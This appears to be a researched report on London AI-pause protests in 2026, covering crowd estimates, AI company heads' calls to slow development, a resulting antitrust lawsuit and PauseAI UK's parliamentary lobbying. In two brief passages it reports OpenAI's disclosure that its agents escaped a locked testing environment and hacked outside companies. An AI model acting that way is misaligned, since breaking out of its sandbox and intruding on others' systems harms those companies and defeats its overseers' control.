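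Outside DeepMind, Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that people who disagreed about much else had all concluded that AI should slow down. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, talked about autonomous weapons and argued from the history of nuclear weapons that states can choose to cooperate. Other speakers had different priorities. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Evans heard the crowd boo when someone warned that automation would mean more fossil fuels and nuclear power. The speeches covered so many topics that a passer-by could easily have missed PauseAI's formal demand, which was for a conditional statement from some chief executives.

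The day ended in a church hall with a hot meal and an "assembly". People sat in small groups, discussed what worried them and what should happen next, and reported back to the room. One table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Everyone there had chosen to come, so this wasn't a citizens' assembly in Pull the Plug's sense, and its conclusions can't be treated as the views of the public.

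#### How many people came

| Count | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Evans | The opening rally on Pentonville Road |
| "a couple of hundred" | MIT Technology Review | The crowd, in round terms |
| about 300 | Transformer; PauseAI wrote "more than 300" that day | The largest number present at one time |
| 500 | Pull the Plug, as Transformer reports | Everyone who took part during the day, including at the assembly |
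| "thousands" | A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK | A personal impression |

All of these estimates except the last could be roughly right, since people came and went and Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, has said nobody could see the whole crowd at once. "Thousands" is far above even the organisers' figures and is almost certainly wrong. The best estimate for the march itself is about 300, several times the turnout of June 2025.

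PauseAI's part in that growth is less clear. Miller has said that his group had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug, but another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI. By that guess, PauseAI would have brought about 75 people, only slightly more than in June 2025, when there was a conference in town.

#### What people made of it

Transformer's reporter was sympathetic and thought the march might lay the foundations of a mass movement, but noted that it was tiny compared with London's big protests. The people interviewed had very different motives. A picture-book author and illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A computing graduate doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but the speed of progress had alarmed him.

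Evans mostly made fun of the marchers, whom he found miserable and obedient. But he also argued that experts in the 1970s had expected the silicon chip to abolish most jobs, and that new technology has created more work than it destroyed. That is a reasonable reply to fears of unemployment, but it doesn't address the argument about extinction. He also pointed out that a speaker who called for binding regulations had not explained how anyone would enforce them. PauseAI has published an answer, based on tracking chips and inspecting data centres, but Evans was evidently unaware of it.

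Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who marched. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* describes "a lot of AI hype" in the speeches, and argues that talk of an all-powerful future AI repeated the industry's claims about its products and ignored the places where people encounter AI. Another marcher, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, complained instead that the day felt like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies, in which a few references to extinction got lost. This marcher was unlikely to join another march that PauseAI ran with a group they disliked.

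The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer enjoyed the march but had yet another interpretation of "pause", as time for people to "decide together what we are building". By contrast, a chief executive could meet PauseAI's demand without giving the public any say.

#### The case for marching together

Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that campaigners did not have to choose between harms people already feel and less likely but very serious future ones. In a speech, Fournes argued instead that a call to slow down deserves more attention when it comes from people who disagree about the reasons. PauseAI UK also has a recruiting motive, as it regards fears about jobs and killer robots as stepping stones to concern about extinction. Transformer cites research by Social Change Lab which found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see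 AI as a threat.

The two campaigns share some concerns with the wider public. Real Media cites a representative British survey in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gains and speed. That is a much weaker position than wanting development to stop. The alliance probably made the march bigger but PauseAI's own message less noticeable. That may have been worthwhile for PauseAI, which had struggled to get 20 people to Parliament Square a year earlier.

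### What the company heads have said since the march

Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, moved towards PauseAI's position over the following months. According to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June 2026, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. By the end of the month he had told reporters that he had discussed "the need to pace" AI development with White House officials.

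That month, Hassabis proposed that developers give new models to an American standards body 30 days before launch. Semafor reports that if the body found major risks, the companies could coordinate a slowdown.

Employees were organising as well. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". The tools would still help with PauseAI's second condition, which requires a reliable way to check on everyone else.

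The strongest statements came on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, agreed with him in posts the same day, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Amodei also called for independent auditors and global cooperation, which is close to PauseAI's conditions, but he proposed a slowdown in which "progress will still seem fast", while PauseAI wants a halt. He went beyond supporting a pause in principle, though, because he was talking about what companies should do now and not only what they should do if everyone agreed.

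The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Amodei's essay came a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's point about commercial races but noted that Anthropic was winning this one and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

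Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the September statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, and that customers lose out when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

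Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the American government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. An exemption seemed to have little political support, since President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under one.

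The lawsuit complicates the pause in principle, because "I will stop if my competitors stop" is the kind of public signal that the plaintiffs call collusion. PauseAI's wording is probably safer than a direct promise between companies, because it asks company heads to support a treaty. Only governments can make treaties, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may lobby governments. A cautious company lawyer might still advise against making such a statement while the case is open.

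In late November, Amodei (2026) followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts five principles, including outside evaluators with employee-like access and a "speed limit" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a limit would address the runaway process that PauseAI fears most, but companies could presumably keep building stronger models within it.

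## Protests at Downing Street and pressure on Parliament, 2025 and 2026

PauseAI wants a treaty, which company heads can endorse but only governments can sign. In autumn 2025, soon after 63 politicians had signed its letter to Demis Hassabis, PauseAI UK began working inside Parliament as well as protesting outside it. A year later it took its protests to Downing Street, while AI researchers' warnings of human extinction were being widely reported. The news coverage and the protests came so close together that it is hard to tell which one politicians were responding to.

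### PauseAI UK's work in Parliament

In October 2025 the group showed a documentary in Parliament about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed. Michaël Trazzi, who had been on hunger strike outside DeepMind the month before, made the film. PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* reports that volunteers and MPs attended, and that Miller spoke about the fight between AI lobbyists and the bill's supporters. Miller later said that two MPs, one peer and four or five parliamentary staff had come. The screening came after the British government had delayed its own AI bill, possibly until 2027 or later.

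The group reached more MPs in December, when they debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the second debating chamber of the House of Commons. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that three MPs used its notes: Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and two independents, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam. None of them belonged to Labour, the governing party, whose votes would decide whether any AI bill passed.

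A Westminster Hall debate lets MPs put a case to a minister but cannot make law, and no law followed from this one. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, cites a House of Commons Library paper of 14 October 2026 which found that Britain still had no law specifically regulating AI. Ministers had talked about binding rules for the most powerful models, but Britain still relied mostly on existing laws and the regulators of individual industries.

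PauseAI UK also tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament. One of the group's proposals would create a way to tell AISI, the government's AI testing body, about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. Mohamed tabled one of the amendments, while Lake stayed in touch but did not table one. When Miller described the effort in 2026, he was still asking other MPs to co-sign Mohamed's amendment. Amendments from independent MPs rarely pass unless ministers support them.

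The reporting proposal would not slow AI development, so someone who opposes a pause could support it, as with the demands over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It became more obviously relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies. The group has since started campaigning for a law on developers' liability for the harm their systems cause, which Miller thinks is the most useful AI law Britain could realistically pass soon.

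It is uncertain how much influence the group gained from this work. Miller wrote that the memo and speeches had put it in "a strong position" to work with MPs on amendments, and a sympathetic critic asked how he knew. He mainly pointed to Mohamed, who had also asked for the group's input before questioning ministers in the Commons, which shows a real working relationship, but with only one MP.

### September 2026

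Early that month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then said he personally believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he meant future superintelligent systems, not those already on sale. Some coverage made the danger sound closer. In the *Westminster Extra*, Foot gave the deadline as "the end of the decade", about four years away instead of ten.

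The warnings were more believable because people had just read about AI agents breaking into companies' computers. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people joined the campaign within days. Miller told him that the group had grown fairly steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street that week. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a volunteer who helped organise an "emergency protest" after Coxon's resignation, most likely this one. She had put her astrophysics degree at Leicester on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years.

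Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 16 September. Tuesday is more likely, because Foot's article includes an interview with Miller at the protest and photographs of the crowd, whereas IBTimes UK used a stock picture. People may also have gathered on both days. Foot does not say how many came.

#### Were the warnings marketing?

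Some sceptics told the public not to take the warnings at face value. They suspected political brinkmanship between the United States and China, or a marketing ploy, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Miller called the suspicion "totally understandable" and said "I wish it was a hoax", but he thought the sceptics were wrong because many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk.

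His answer is strongest for people with nothing to sell, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The marketing theory also doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his job and accused his employer of recklessness. The theory is harder to dismiss when company heads issue the warnings, especially at Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a warning can be true even if it helps a company's sales, so the motive doesn't show how large the risk is.

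Miller also argued that pausing AI is easier than dealing with climate change, because nobody has to stop using energy. That is probably right for ordinary people, but a pause may be harder for governments. A country that cuts its emissions alone still does some good, while one that pauses AI alone may only let a rival take the lead.

#### The government's response

On the Tuesday of the protest, Louise Haigh, first secretary of state and deputy to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, spoke about AI at the Trades Union Congress in Brighton. She wanted ministers to "heed the warnings" of the people leading AI development, and said Britain was willing to cooperate with other countries to protect the public and national security. She spoke of "huge risks" if the right guard-rails were not in place.

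This was much warmer than Rishi Sunak's advice in 2023 not to be "alarmist". But in the remarks Foot quotes, Haigh promised neither a pause nor a law. She wanted to heed warnings from the people building AI rather than from the protesters outside Downing Street.

### The marches of November and December 2026

PauseAI UK held its next big rally on Saturday 21 November. The marchers met outside the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place and walked to Downing Street. The Turkish news agency Anadolu's report *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* confirms the route and the organiser. On placards described in the report, marchers called AI the stupidest way to die and said it was not too late to regulate.

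The turnout is less certain. CiudadCCS reports nearly 1,000 people. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, also gives about 1,000 and notes that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. Neither outlet is a strong source for the size of a London crowd, and the figure may have come from the organisers. Anadolu, which interviewed people about the march, wrote of "hundreds" in two separate reports. A crowd of 800 or 900 would fit all these accounts, but the crowd could have been considerably smaller if the organisers overstated it.

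The organisers demanded an international treaty to temporarily halt the training of the most advanced models, along with binding rules for developing them. Speakers also asked the British government for stricter regulation. One marcher compared a worldwide ban on superintelligence to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC ban is a good example of countries agreeing to give up a profitable product, but manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, and superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

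A 33-year-old who gave his name only as Chris told Anadolu he knew his fears sounded crazy, like science fiction. According to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, he had come because experts were warning that AI might pass human level and reach superintelligence within a year or two.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a second march along the same route. They called it the March Against the Machines, the same name as the joint march in February. Mills reports that hundreds of people marched behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. The marchers included the activist Daze Aghaji and Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good Law Project, which campaigns through the courts.

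The demands were mostly about present-day problems. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists copyright theft, misinformation, loss of privacy and environmental damage, and invites people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. It asks for regulation and democratic oversight but not for a pause. Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report in Telugu, mentions fears about lost jobs and growing inequality. Green Christian, an environmental group that supported the march, added "psycho-spiritual" effects and cited Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on protecting the human person in an age of AI.

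Afterwards the organisers held a public meeting on the results of the citizens' assembly. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes the assembly as "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". It was the kind of assembly Pull the Plug campaigns for, although the group originally wanted assemblies to make binding decisions.

PauseAI UK does not appear among the organisers, though some of its members may well have come. The two campaigns had marched together in February but now held separate marches a fortnight apart. Marching separately probably made PauseAI's demand easier to notice, which some of its supporters had wanted after the February march.

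The two campaigns still borrowed each other's arguments. In September a Pull the Plug activist interrupted a panel at a design company's AI event in London. She told the speakers that people were frightened to hear that AI had a 10% chance of destroying everyone within ten years and that data centres were causing drought, according to Anadolu's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*.

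### Do the protests double every seven months?

In its 2026 fundraising appeal, PauseAI UK wrote that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 at the February march to about 710 at the November rally 8.7 months later (300 × 2^(8.7/7)).

The answer depends on two uncertain numbers. The February march was joint, and PauseAI may have brought only about half of the marchers. The November crowd was between several hundred and 1,000 people, and the last column of the table uses 500 as an example of a low count.

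| PauseAI's share of the February march | Predicted for 21 November | Doubling time if 1,000 came | Doubling time if 500 came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 710 | 5.0 months | 11.9 months |
| 150 | about 360 | 3.2 months | 5.0 months |

PauseAI UK did better than its own rule required on either baseline if 1,000 people marched, but only on the lower baseline if 500 did. The group had also aimed to hold a protest at least twice as large as February's, which it did if 600 or more people came.

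The sympathetic critic had objected that using the full 300 exaggerated PauseAI's growth. Miller accepted that this "could definitely be fair", but thought 150 was a bit low because many people had come for both campaigns. However, he stated in his appeal that the two groups were "represented in equal numbers", which would put PauseAI's share at 150. The objection now has the opposite effect, because a smaller crowd in February makes the growth up to November look faster.

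These figures do not confirm a steady doubling every seven months, because the result depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the protest of about 20 people in May 2024 to the full 300 in February 2026 gives a doubling time of five and a half months, but starting from the equally small protest of February 2025 gives just over three. Miller has said that he did not intend seven months to be taken seriously as a specific number, and only wanted people to see that the protests were growing and that the growth was accelerating.

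PauseAI UK attributes the growth to more people becoming worried as AI improves. But Miller defended the poor turnout of February 2025 by saying that attendance is "always strongly correlated" with the work put into organising. If so, the trend partly reflects how much time a very small staff had. Miller also described September 2026 as a sudden jump. The November crowd is better evidence that dramatic news brings people in than that protests grow at a fixed rate. Even then, most of the new supporters did not march. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most one in twenty did.

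The group's most ambitious plan depends on its growth rate. The plan is that a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms the public, a million people march through Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause. If turnout doubled every seven months from 1,000 marchers, PauseAI UK would reach a million in about September 2032. The critic calculated that this trend would produce only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, when he thought AI might already outperform top experts. The disaster would then have to multiply the crowd a hundredfold to reach a million.

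He put the chance of the whole scenario at roughly 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of the disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller replied that the last two are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He put the chance of the disaster at 30% and the chance of a response to it as "fairly high". If "fairly high" means 50%, the total rises to 7.5%. Miller's reasoning about probability is right, but all of these inputs are guesses.

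### What moved politicians in 2026

On 12 September, three days before the protest, IBTimes UK reported that more than 70 MPs and peers were urging Burnham to support restrictions on artificial superintelligence. This part of the political reaction came too early for the protest to have caused it, but PauseAI UK's earlier lobbying may have helped. The group had briefed every MP the previous December, and 63 politicians, including MPs and peers, had signed its letter about Google.

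But ControlAI also lobbies British politicians, and it concentrates on preventing superintelligence, so the appeal to Burnham was at least as close to its demands as to PauseAI's. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. More than 108,000 people had signed it by the time of PauseAI's November newsletter. A politician who backs limits on superintelligence could have got the idea from any of these groups, or from the news.

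A week after the protest, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to a hearing on 13 October. Koopman (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*, reports that MPs planned to ask whether safety testing should be compulsory, whether regulators should be able to block a release, and what would make a company stop developing a powerful model. PauseAI UK had been raising similar questions for years, but Byrne cited "the warnings of industry leaders and whistleblowers in recent weeks" as his reason and did not mention protesters. Neither did Haigh in the remarks Foot quotes.

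Politicians also heard about the danger from people with far more access to them than the protesters had. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reports that King Charles warned AI executives of existential dangers at a summit in Scotland on 17 September, where nobody made any commitments. The king had handed Nvidia's chief executive a letter on the subject the previous autumn. A week after the summit, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, was among the European technology leaders who called for global cooperation on regulation, according to *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’* (Forsdick, 2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also called for an AI law and an independent regulator, but its concern was risks to human rights.

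The news therefore explains most of the September reaction better than the protests do. PauseAI UK could still have had an effect by giving alarmed people something to join and a specific demand to repeat. It had planned that after a frightening AI incident, volunteers would get the idea of a global pause into every major newspaper article and protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations. In September the group got press coverage and many recruits, but its protests were far from daily.

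Miller has not cited any study that measures how AI protests affect public opinion or policy, but he has compared Britain with other countries. London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, and he considers the British public and politicians more aware of the risks than those elsewhere. He concedes that there are "a million confounders". London also has DeepMind, AISI and hundreds of AI safety researchers, any of which could explain both the awareness and the size of the protests. A more convincing test would compare MPs whose constituents had lobbied them with similar MPs whose constituents had not, or survey the same people before and after a march. Survey results would have been hard to interpret in September 2026, because almost everyone who heard about the protest had also heard about Coxon.
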